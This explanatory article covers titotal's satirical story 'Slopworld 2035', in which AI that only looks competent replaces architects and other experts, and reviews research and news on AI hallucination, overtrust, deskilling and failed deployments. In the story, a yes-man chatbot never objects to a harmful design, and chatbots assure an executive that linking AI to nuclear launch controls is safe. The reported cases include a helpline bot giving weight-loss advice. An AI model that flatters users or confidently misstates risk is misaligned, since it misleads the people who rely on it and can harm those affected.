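# Slopworld 2035: titotal's scenario of society damaged by mediocre AI

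## The story, its author and its reception

"Slopworld 2035: The dangers of mediocre AI" is a science fiction story with a long commentary by the pseudonymous physicist titotal. titotal published it on 14 April 2025 in a Substack newsletter and on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where many readers worry about the dangers of AI. In the story, companies replace human experts with AI that cannot do the experts' work. Buildings, science, schools and power supplies get worse, and eventually a faulty warning system starts a nuclear war.

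Most stories in which AI destroys humanity depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. titotal wanted to write one in which the AI is "dumber than us" and the ruin comes from hype, greed and contempt for expertise. The story's mediocre AI sounds competent but does a job worse than the human experts it replaces. It is usually a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they are prone to hallucination, which means they produce false statements and present them as fact.

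Slop is low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. Some writers define it more narrowly. The programmer Simon Willison uses the word only for AI-generated content that is both unrequested and unreviewed, while the encyclopedia article *AI slop* emphasizes volume and the pursuit of clicks or money. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society chose "slop" as their Word of the Year for 2025, after titotal's post appeared. titotal extends the term from text and pictures to a whole society. A customer did request the apartment building that opens the story, but nobody competent reviewed it.

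### The author and the post

titotal works on computational materials science and has spent nine years in academic physics and materials research. On the EA Forum titotal professes scepticism about existential risk from AI (the risk that it wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it) and about Rationalism, the movement that grew up around LessWrong. That scepticism does not extend to every danger. In comments there, titotal calls extinction risk "massively overblown" but is seriously concerned about smaller harms, and refuses to join any movement that cares about extinction alone, partly on the ground that such a movement helps AI companies with their marketing.

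titotal had already predicted a slowdown in AI progress in July 2024. In *titotal's Quick takes*, a running thread of short comments, titotal wrote that the industry was full of unjustified hype, that hallucinations severely limited what LLMs could do, and that their progress seemed to be slowing as public data ran out and costs rose. The slowdown did not come, and titotal has since written of AI "cracking" Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. In the Slopworld commentary, titotal had already softened the 2024 prediction, granting that AI had improved meaningfully and would keep improving.

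The post begins with the story, then goes through 18 present-day trends that the story draws on, from companies that game AI tests to armies that use AI to pick targets. In the last part, titotal judges the whole scenario "very unlikely", though likelier than the usual stories of superintelligent takeover. titotal acknowledges that the section on trends has limits, since a handful of news articles does not show that a problem is large, every new technology sets off some moral panic, and much of the material came from newsletters and podcasts by committed AI sceptics. The section collects warning signs, and titotal did not look for cases where AI had worked well.

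Eleven days earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. Its writers said they aimed for predictive accuracy and promised prizes for the best alternative scenarios. titotal names *AI 2027* only once, while rejecting the idea of an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems improve their successors. titotal calls the Slopworld story a pushback against "the other scary stories going around", so it is aimed at a whole genre. titotal does not claim that the story is accurate, and warns that readers of fiction suspend disbelief, which is the wrong frame of mind for judging a forecast, and that a storyteller has to narrate one outcome as if it were certain.

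### The architecture episode

titotal chose architecture by asking which job sounds easy to replace with AI and really isn't. Outsiders think of architects as people who design floor plans, and floor plans are a very small part of the work. titotal, who is no architect, took the professional details from online discussions of what the job involves.

A corporation called Vastum buys the architecture firm HBM, announces that it will fire 99% of the architects and replaces them with a chatbot. Thom Bradley, a developer planning a small apartment complex, signs a contract and decides to design the building himself. He tells the bot what he wants and gets back a nearly photorealistic 3D model that he can view from any angle. He asks for another large window, and after a while the bot produces a new model that includes it. Thom hates modern architecture, so he asks for art deco, with an ornate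 set of steps into the atrium. The rooms sometimes change places for no apparent reason, but he can fix this with a few more tries.

Very little of this is an AI designing a building. Vastum had bought up the major architectural software companies and tried to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from their data. The agents were too unreliable to put in front of a customer like Thom. So Vastum built something else:

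1. The chatbot has a single task, which is to turn Thom's requests into entries in a specification file. The file has fields for the building's outer dimensions and number of storeys, followed by a list of rooms, each with details such as the number of windows and the floor material.
2. A conventional program, written by hand, reads the file and assembles the building in existing 3D software. It draws on a large library of prefabricated rooms and squeezes them where they do not fit.
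3. The chatbot still makes regular mistakes. Whenever the system flags that a customer is getting frustrated, underpaid workers in India secretly step in for the bot and try to carry out the request themselves.
4. The one architect whom Vastum has quietly kept on goes through the finished design, on an absurdly short deadline, and swaps the materials for the cheapest ones that look similar.

Stealth outsourcing is when a company sells the work of hidden human workers as the work of AI, and titotal based this part of the story on real companies. In the story, the disguise is so convincing that a few people take Thom's chatbot as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities.

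Then the contractors start to build. The basement is in the wrong place for the local pipes, and connecting it takes expensive tunnelling. The design has no boiler room, so a ground-floor apartment has to become one. The windows let in so much heat in summer that the residents' air-conditioning bills soar, and the ventilation suits a drier climate, so they have black mould all year. Some rooms are too narrow to use as intended, and wheelchair users can't get past Thom's steps.

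These defects follow from how Vastum divided the work. The specification file describes the building but not the site, so it leaves out the pipes, the sun and the humidity. The rooms are narrow because a program squeezed stock parts into a fixed outline. The steps are there because the bot, which titotal calls a yes-man, could not tell Thom that they were a bad idea. An architect's job includes knowing the place, noticing what the client forgot to ask for, and refusing bad requests. None of this shows up in a 3D model, so a customer comparing the chatbot's pictures with an architect's would see no difference.

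Thom profits from Vastum's work, even though a product this bad should fail in an ordinary market. Vastum charges so little that he makes more than he would have with a normal firm, even after he pays for the repairs his lawyers can't get him out of. He faces few legal constraints because the government has repealed the Americans with Disabilities Act and waived all rules and liability for new buildings, except the requirement that they stand up. Vastum loses a lot of money on the work, but its investors cover the losses. They are betting that it will capture the market first and turn a profit once the AI improves, as Vastum assures them it will.

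The residents pay for the cooling and live with the mould. They had no say in the choice of architect, and they cannot easily move out in a housing crisis. The person who picks the product does not have to live with it, a problem economists would recognise. Better-informed buyers would not fix this, because Thom could know everything about Vastum's methods and still sign.

### From stalled progress to nuclear war

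The story then goes back to how Vastum became so strong. The title gives the year 2035, but the text dates few events. The boom goes wild in the latter half of the 2020s, and later a newly elected President Newsom takes office, which cannot happen before January 2029. titotal dates the rest only to a "nearish future".

At first experts use AI sensibly, for routine tasks, and learn to work around its errors. But bad decisions by the US government have brought the world economy close to collapse, and only enthusiasm for AI is holding it up. Investors and the government have spent far more on AI than a modest rise in productivity could justify. They expect a machine that will improve itself into a superintelligence, but it does not arrive. AI companies train their models to do ever better on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to score AI systems, but the gains do not carry over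 to the work investors were promised. Progress is slow wherever good data is scarce. The companies hide this by patching whatever errors attract attention. When sceptics point out that image generators cannot draw a clock showing a given time, for instance, a company makes masses of synthetic clock pictures and trains the next model on them.

This keeps the money coming for a few years. Then user numbers begin to stagnate, and the companies need AI to take over jobs quickly, before the bubble bursts. In almost every lucrative field, AI is not good enough to replace experts, but the companies replace them anyway. Their model is "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software and hardly check it. Vibe architecture, vibe medicine, vibe therapy and vibe education follow. Employers come to prefer graduates who did their degrees with ChatGPT, because they believe talking to AI is now the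 skill that matters.

Experts object, with academics showing that AI-made city plans are making traffic worse and journalists reporting suicides among users of therapy bots. The technology companies, which by now control social media and most of the press, respond with a campaign against experts. They tell the general public that scientists are snobs who waste taxes, and the wealthy that human science is slow and corrupt. Leading journals bring AI into peer review and accept papers written by AI. Paper mills turn out near-identical studies and announce a breakthrough every month or so. Newspapers, partly written by AI, report the breakthroughs breathlessly, and politicians cite them to justify cutting university research grants.

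Education declines next. Readers switch from books to abridged books, then to one-page summaries, and finally ask the chatbot what to think of the argument. Politicians see no reason to pay for professors or teachers when every child can have an AI tutor. Many people come to regard a chatbot as their best friend and most trusted source, which gives its owners great power over public opinion. AI does reach human level in this world, but mostly because human abilities have declined. titotal insists that the executives are not plotting any of this. Most are sincere and suffer from the same decline as their customers.

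Most representatives in both parties own shares in AI companies. The Democrats decide they have a "billionaire gap" and form their own alliance with technology executives. The parties then compete mainly over whether the companies in charge should look "woke" or "anti-woke". Opposition to AI is popular on the left, but the platforms suppress it. Many of the unemployed become "data drones", who earn less than the minimum wage for wearing glasses that record their lives as training data. They lose the job if they complain.

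By this stage a shrinking group of real experts is holding basic services together. With fewer experts to learn from, the AI systems start to get worse. Aviation loses 90% of its air traffic controllers, and planes crash. There are blackouts after the electricity market specialists are fired, and random shortages of household goods after the logistics specialists are fired. Officials and companies blame diversity policies or Chinese saboteurs, and new AI contracts continue to be signed.

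In the last step, a Vastum loyalist whom the government has put in charge of military reform asks an LLM for advice, and it recommends adding AI to the nuclear early-warning system. The developers rely heavily on AI tools to build the new version. An AI code checker reports no errors, and the system does very well on "nuclear safety benchmarks" covering more than a million hours of simulation. The chief executive asks a chatbot ten times whether connecting the system to the launch controls is wise, and gets several detailed reports saying that nothing can go wrong. A few months later the system mistakes a cluster of escaped balloons for incoming missiles. The code checker and the chatbot are the same sort of product as the system they are checking, and asking one chatbot ten times does not produce ten independent opinions. The benchmarks repeat the mistake that began the story, which was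 treating a test score as proof of competence.

titotal keeps some of the harshest pages for the AI safety movement, the researchers and activists who try to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. In the story most of them believe the hype. They criticise individual companies, but their constant message that an intelligence explosion is near works as advertising for Vastum. A few join the popular campaign against AI, and many others find it too "woke" and too doubtful about AGI. A protest of their own draws a few hundred people. The rest court the Trump administration, and lose all influence when Newsom wins in a landslide. They put every AI failure down to misalignment. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and values its makers or users intend.) After some failed predictions and the rise of an extremist splinter group, the public stops listening, although AI is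 by then destroying the world in a way they had not been looking for. This is satire, but it dramatises the charge that titotal makes in earnest elsewhere, that talk of extinction helps to sell the product.

### What has to be true for the story to work

On the technical side, the scenario requires AI to become better than it was in April 2025, at least at appearing competent, while still falling short of real professional work. High benchmark scores must keep failing to translate into good performance on the job, and skill at coding must not lead to real superintelligence. The AI's errors must also stay hard for laypeople to spot, because it states them as confidently as its correct answers.

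The scenario's business assumptions are that investors will fund losses for years, that buyers will choose on price without suffering the results, and that companies can hide the human labour behind their products. titotal borrows Cory Doctorow's word "enshittification", for the way online platforms get worse once their users are trapped, and imagines this happening to everything at once. It can last only if no firm of human architects can win back the market by selling better buildings. The housing crisis explains why tenants put up with Vastum. titotal gives no such reason for hospitals or for wealthy clients, who could presumably keep paying for a human.

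The scenario also requires the public to rely on AI more than its accuracy warrants. People must lose skills by handing work to machines (deskilling), until few can tell a good result from a bad one. Taste is affected too. In the story, a blogger finds that the average person prefers Vastum's buildings to those of human architects. Experts could correct the record, but their warnings are easy to dismiss because they have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs.

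The scenario depends most on its political assumptions. It requires governments to remove regulation and liability, both major parties to side with the industry, a few owners to control the media, and a popular backlash to fail. titotal doubts this part most, and admits that the plot needs an extreme turn towards oligarchy to keep voters from stopping it. The final scene also requires a military that lets software launch nuclear weapons.

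Some of the story's episodes depend on fewer conditions than others. Thom's building requires a cheap product, patient investors, weak liability law and tenants with nowhere else to go, so it could happen in a country where most of the later plot never occurs. The nuclear war requires nearly all of the conditions. Doubts about the ending are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the early episodes, and evidence that AI products are shoddy does little to support the ending.

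### Reception

The post attracted little attention. On LessWrong, where readers vote posts up and down, it has 22 points and six comments. Only three of the 17 posts titotal published there between April 2023 and June 2025 scored lower, and the median is 70 points. Two months after Slopworld, titotal's long critique of the forecasting models behind AI 2027 reached 376 points and 40 comments, so readers there were evidently willing to reward titotal for disagreeing with them. The posts they liked best, such as an experiment on lopsided chess games (327 points) and an investigation of nanotechnology (161), test a specific claim, and a satirical story gives them less to check.

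The story did somewhat better on the EA Forum, where it has 87 karma, the forum's term for a post's score. titotal states in the first line of the post that no AI helped to write it. The only comment is a summary that the forum's team generated automatically.

A later essay suggests that the story left only a faint impression. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, posted on LessWrong, Kendiukhov (2026) complained that writers about AI catastrophe nearly always assume fairly competent humans, and that scenarios of extreme incompetence did not seem to exist. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Kendiukhov discussed AI 2027 and several other well-known stories without mentioning Slopworld, which had been on the same site for almost a year. This is only one writer's omission, and it may not have been an oversight, since Kendiukhov was asking about AI at or above the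 human level and may not have counted a story about AI below it.

Kendiukhov's own proposal is quite different from titotal's. It concerns AI that is slightly better than humans in the fields that matter and can do new scientific work, but cannot improve itself explosively. Kendiukhov writes that such systems "are not producing slop". They have recognisably bad goals and work with human sympathisers on an engineered virus, slowly and partly in public view, while the people with the power to stop them are busy, unconvinced or taking part. Human incompetence in this scenario means failing to stop a capable enemy, whereas in Slopworld, which has no enemy, it means trusting a product that does not work.

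One reader, replying to Kendiukhov, described a world much closer to titotal's, with an internet so full of slop, scams and insecure code that people return to paper and ink and chip production mostly stops. The reader pointed out that AI research depends on many things working, so such a disaster could shut down AI development while leaving human survivors. The objection applies to Slopworld too. Its data centres need the power grid and supply chains that its AI is ruining, yet Vastum's systems keep running through the blackouts until the balloons appear.

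## Studies of AI errors, trust in AI and loss of skill

Vastum's business depends on AI that makes mistakes confidently, customers who do not notice them, and a public that slowly loses the ability to notice. Researchers have studied all three with real products and real people, and have good evidence that AI makes confident mistakes and that people trust it too much. Their results on loss of skill conflict, and much depends on how people use the AI.

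### Confident errors

titotal's own demonstration was a single exchange in April 2025. titotal asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, to compare two pictures of elephants, and got back a detailed and convincing comparison. titotal had not uploaded any pictures. titotal assumed that Google would soon fix this particular fault, and worried more about confident invention in general.

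One exchange says nothing about how often this happens. Better figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions. They cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

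hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the proportion of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets five wrong and declines five has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it gave false answers to only 5% of the questions.

Leading models differ enormously on this. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers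 minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a little arithmetic, the published scores give the approximate share of all questions that a model gets wrong:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon but also gives about eight times as many false answers. A customer who cannot check the answers might be safer with Argon, but would probably find Claude more impressive because it answers most questions. The questions are hard, and the firm has removed those that had become too easy, so the table overstates how often the models err in everyday use. The table also measures recall, and a model that looks things up may do better.

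OpenAI's models have improved quickly but not steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate on an older version of the test had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra, although it scores higher overall. Confident error is still common at the end of 2026, as titotal expected, but Argon's 4% shows that a developer can build a model that usually admits ignorance.

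titotal argued that a machine that is right 95% of the time and talks plausible nonsense the other 5% can be very dangerous. One reason is that errors accumulate over a long task. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, two steps in a row are both right with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For 20 steps the figure is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. To finish all 20 correctly 95% of the time, the machine would need an accuracy of about 99.7% at each step.

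This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that any single error ruins the result and that nobody checks the work. If a reviewer catches and corrects four out of five errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of a flawless result rises from 36% to 82%. Vastum's customers would need a reviewer that good, but the company has fired nearly all of its architects.

### Whether people notice

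Ordinary users are poor reviewers of AI text that reads well. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and the rest by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Physicians had already graded the AI's answers as high or low in accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow their advice.

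The story depends on this kind of overtrust. GPT-3 is very old, and newer models make fewer medical mistakes. But they also write better, so their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

People trust LLMs too much partly because of the style of their answers. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of LLMs' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to convey how sure the model was, people got better at judging the answers' accuracy. A company could make that change to its chatbot if it were willing to sell a product that sounds less certain.

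AI errors can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

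That is a serious loss, and the doctors had just learned about the limits of AI. Yet they clearly did not accept all of its advice. If they had simply copied the advice on three of the six cases, their scores would presumably have fallen much further. Their knowledge gave them partial protection that Thom Bradley, who designs an apartment building with no training, lacks.

### Learning less and losing skill

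As evidence for the story's decline in human thinking, titotal cites a survey, Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025). Gerlich questioned 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more had weaker critical thinking. Cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a tool, accounted for much of the link. People with more education were more likely to check what the AI told them.

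A correlation like this cannot show that AI caused the weakness. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Age or schooling may affect both how much people use AI and how well they reason. titotal mentions another paper's finding that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. A preference like that could produce Gerlich's correlation without anyone losing skill. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that a survey measured. titotal wrote that it was too early to know how large the problem of skill loss was.

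Randomised experiments avoid this difficulty because chance decides who gets the AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Some had only their notes and textbooks. Others had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a tutoring version of the same model, which used hints that teachers had prepared and avoided giving away the answer.

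During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the plain chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those who had never had it. The plain chatbot group did not think they had learned less. This fits the story well, since a school that looked only at homework and students' opinions would have concluded that the chatbot was a success. But the damage came from the chatbot's design rather than from AI as such, since the same underlying model did no measurable harm once teachers had shaped how it responded.

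Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among programmers. They gave 52 mostly junior software developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant for help, and the other half had only documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just done. The developers with AI scored 17% lower, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work. Engineer's Codex, a programming newsletter, reports the difference as 0.738 standard deviations, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group's median time was about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the other group, but that difference could be due to chance.

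How the developers used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. InfoQ (2026) reported that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This comparison has the same problem as Gerlich's study. Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, but the developers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

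Both experiments concern people who failed to acquire a skill. The best-known evidence that people lose skills they already had comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use image-recognition software that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked only at examinations done without such software at four Polish centres that had introduced it.

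The 19 doctors were all experienced. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in 648 unaided examinations was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. However, the examinations were not assigned at random, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the season, a different mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the change.

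A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software (GI Genius), while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than finding an adenoma. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the before and after figures did not differ significantly in either group.

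The two studies do not quite contradict each other, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested them once they no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, doctors would look less carefully while they are used to having help, but keep their skill. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error would allow a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

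Other studies offer weak evidence against deskilling. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, doctors' unassisted detection did not decline over three years, but the experience they gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

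### AI that helps experts

AI can also make experts better at their work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, the AI program Transpara rated the risk in each breast X-ray, and the rating determined whether one or two radiologists examined the image. In the other group, two radiologists examined every image without AI.

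The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference may be due to chance. Interim results had shown that the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

This case is very different from Vastum. Transpara does one narrow job, and researchers had validated it on that job before the trial. Radiologists still made the decisions. The researchers then tracked which women developed cancer, so they could have found out if the program was missing tumours, whereas Vastum measures whether the customer likes the picture.

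The trial did not test how well the radiologists read images after the AI was gone, so it leaves open whether they lost skill. They could detect more cancers with AI while getting worse at reading without it, and reading 44% less also gives them less practice. Whether a loss of skill matters depends on how often hospitals will have to do without the program, and on whether they use the time saved to train radiologists or to employ fewer of them.

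### From a few months to ten years

The decline in titotal's scenario takes about ten years, much longer than the periods these studies cover. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within minutes of the task, and Budzyń and colleagues covered six months. Even in the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors took only about two years from their first examination to their last. The results are consistent with a small loss of skill each year that adds up to a large one, but also with a small loss at first and none afterward.

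The studies also change one thing at a time. The Turkish students who relied on the chatbot still had teachers, textbooks and an exam that exposed the problem, whereas in Slopworld all of those get worse at the same time. Most of the doctors in Poland and Norway had learned colonoscopy before they used the software. If a profession's teachers had also learned with AI, it might lose knowledge in a way that trials of today's experts can't detect. Schools and hospitals could equally well adapt, by using tutors that withhold the answer or by having staff sometimes work unaided.

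AI will also change during any long study. These experiments used GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, and any ten-year study would end with products that did not exist when it began. Losing a skill does little harm if the machine that replaced it almost never fails. The loss is most dangerous when the machine fails rarely enough that people stop checking its work but often enough to matter. How long AI will remain in that range depends on technical progress, which experiments on users cannot predict.

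## What happened where organisations put AI to work

titotal's list of present-day trends relied mostly on news about lawyers, charities, shops and armies that had already put AI to work. Twenty months later, there is much more of this news, and some of the trends have clearly grown. But journalists and researchers collect failures far more eagerly than successes, and their reports can't show how often AI fails unless somebody also counts the times it worked.

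### Invented cases in court

titotal mentioned three incidents in which lawyers had filed documents containing a chatbot's inventions. The best-known case of this kind dates from 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. It gained about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has gained about five a day since then. A separate British list, described in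 the barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October, though some are only suspected.

With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only cases in which a court found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed or thought worth mentioning.

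Part of the growth could come from judges looking harder for fake citations. eDiscovery Today doubts this because a better search would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That point is reasonable but not decisive, since a judge who did not suspect a fake citation in 2023 left no decision for anyone to find later. More people are also using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. An increase of that size could not triple the number of cases, but most of the people in the database are non-lawyers representing themselves, and nobody knows how many such people now use a chatbot.

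This also makes the court cases a poor match for Slopworld, where customers replace a competent professional with a machine. Many people who represent themselves could not get a lawyer, and without a chatbot they may have to guess how to fill in the forms. Some of them have presumably won cases with a chatbot's help, but courts do not record when that happens.

A fake citation is also among the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone can look up whether the case exists and the opposing side has good reason to. Hicks warns of a less visible mistake, an argument that cites real cases but harms the client. That is closer to what went wrong with the story's apartment building, and the database can't measure it.

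### Companies that replaced people and took them back

One of titotal's examples is the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity that announced it would replace its helpline staff with a chatbot. The bot advised people with eating disorders to lose weight and measure their body fat with calipers, and the charity soon withdrew it.

Commercial firms have since had similar but milder experiences. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but the assistant continued to handle most conversations.

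In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, and let the staff keep them.

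In both cases the company found out within months or a couple of years that it had gone too far in using AI. Unlike the developer in the story, a bank has to deal with its own growing phone queues, and its customers can complain or leave. Organisations may not discover such mistakes as quickly when their users have little choice, as in prisons, welfare offices or rented housing.

Two reversals are also a tiny and biased sample, because a public apology makes news and a company whose bot works well has little to announce after the first press release. A company whose bot is slightly worse than the people it replaced, but not bad enough to cause a scandal, has even less reason to talk about it.

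### Hidden workers

titotal took the story's stealth outsourcing from the robotaxi company Cruise and from Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where customers leave without passing a till. A remote operator had to intervene every four or five miles in Cruise's cars, titotal wrote, and workers in India reviewed 70% of the shop transactions. Both companies gave milder accounts. Cruise described its remote staff as advising the cars rather than driving them, and Amazon said its reviewers mostly labelled data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. There is nothing dishonest about having people supervise a machine. The deception begins when a company tells buyers or investors that those people are not needed.

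Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders, and claimed that it removed the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the vast majority of orders had required human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In April 2025, the same week as titotal's post, federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million for an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were doing the work by hand and the true automation rate was effectively zero. titotal also included this case, though the charges are only accusations.

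The American cases mainly harmed investors, who thought they were paying for software that would get cheaper as it grew. Drive-through customers probably received the food they ordered.

We can't tell how often companies pass off human work as AI, because those that hide it well don't get caught. The known cases must therefore understate the true number. As AI improves, though, companies have less reason to do this, and work that needed hidden staff in 2022 may cost less to do with AI in 2026.

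### The missing office jobs

The best recent estimate of AI's possible effect on employment comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. The trend from 2005 to 2019 would have led to about 33.4 million, so the shortfall is between 4% and 5%.

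White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to slow hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The researchers warn that AI may not explain all of this, because interest rates went up and many companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution, since the decline began in the spring of 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT came out, when very few employers could have reorganised their offices around it. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The figures for entry-level advertisements are better evidence because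 they compare industries that use AI with the wider economy, but those industries may also have been the ones that overhired.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not show whether titotal was right, because the estimate counts jobs and does not measure the quality of the work. A company hires fewer people when AI does the work well, but also when AI does it badly and the managers do not notice or care. The estimate can also miss damage to people who still have work, such as titotal's girlfriend, a freelance translator. titotal reported that she was getting poor machine translations to "proofread" at a lower rate, though correcting them took nearly as long as translating from scratch.

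The pattern resembles one part of the story. Vastum fires its architects all at once, but a profession can also shrink because it stops hiring beginners. The people now in their fifties keep working, and the shortage of experts comes when they retire. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers also worry that young workers may lose the chance to get the experience they need to advance.

### AI-written papers and reviews

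titotal's evidence that AI was undermining science consisted of about a hundred papers with obvious traces of ChatGPT, an absurd AI-made picture of a rat, and an estimate that AI had written up to 17% of recent reviews for computer science conferences.

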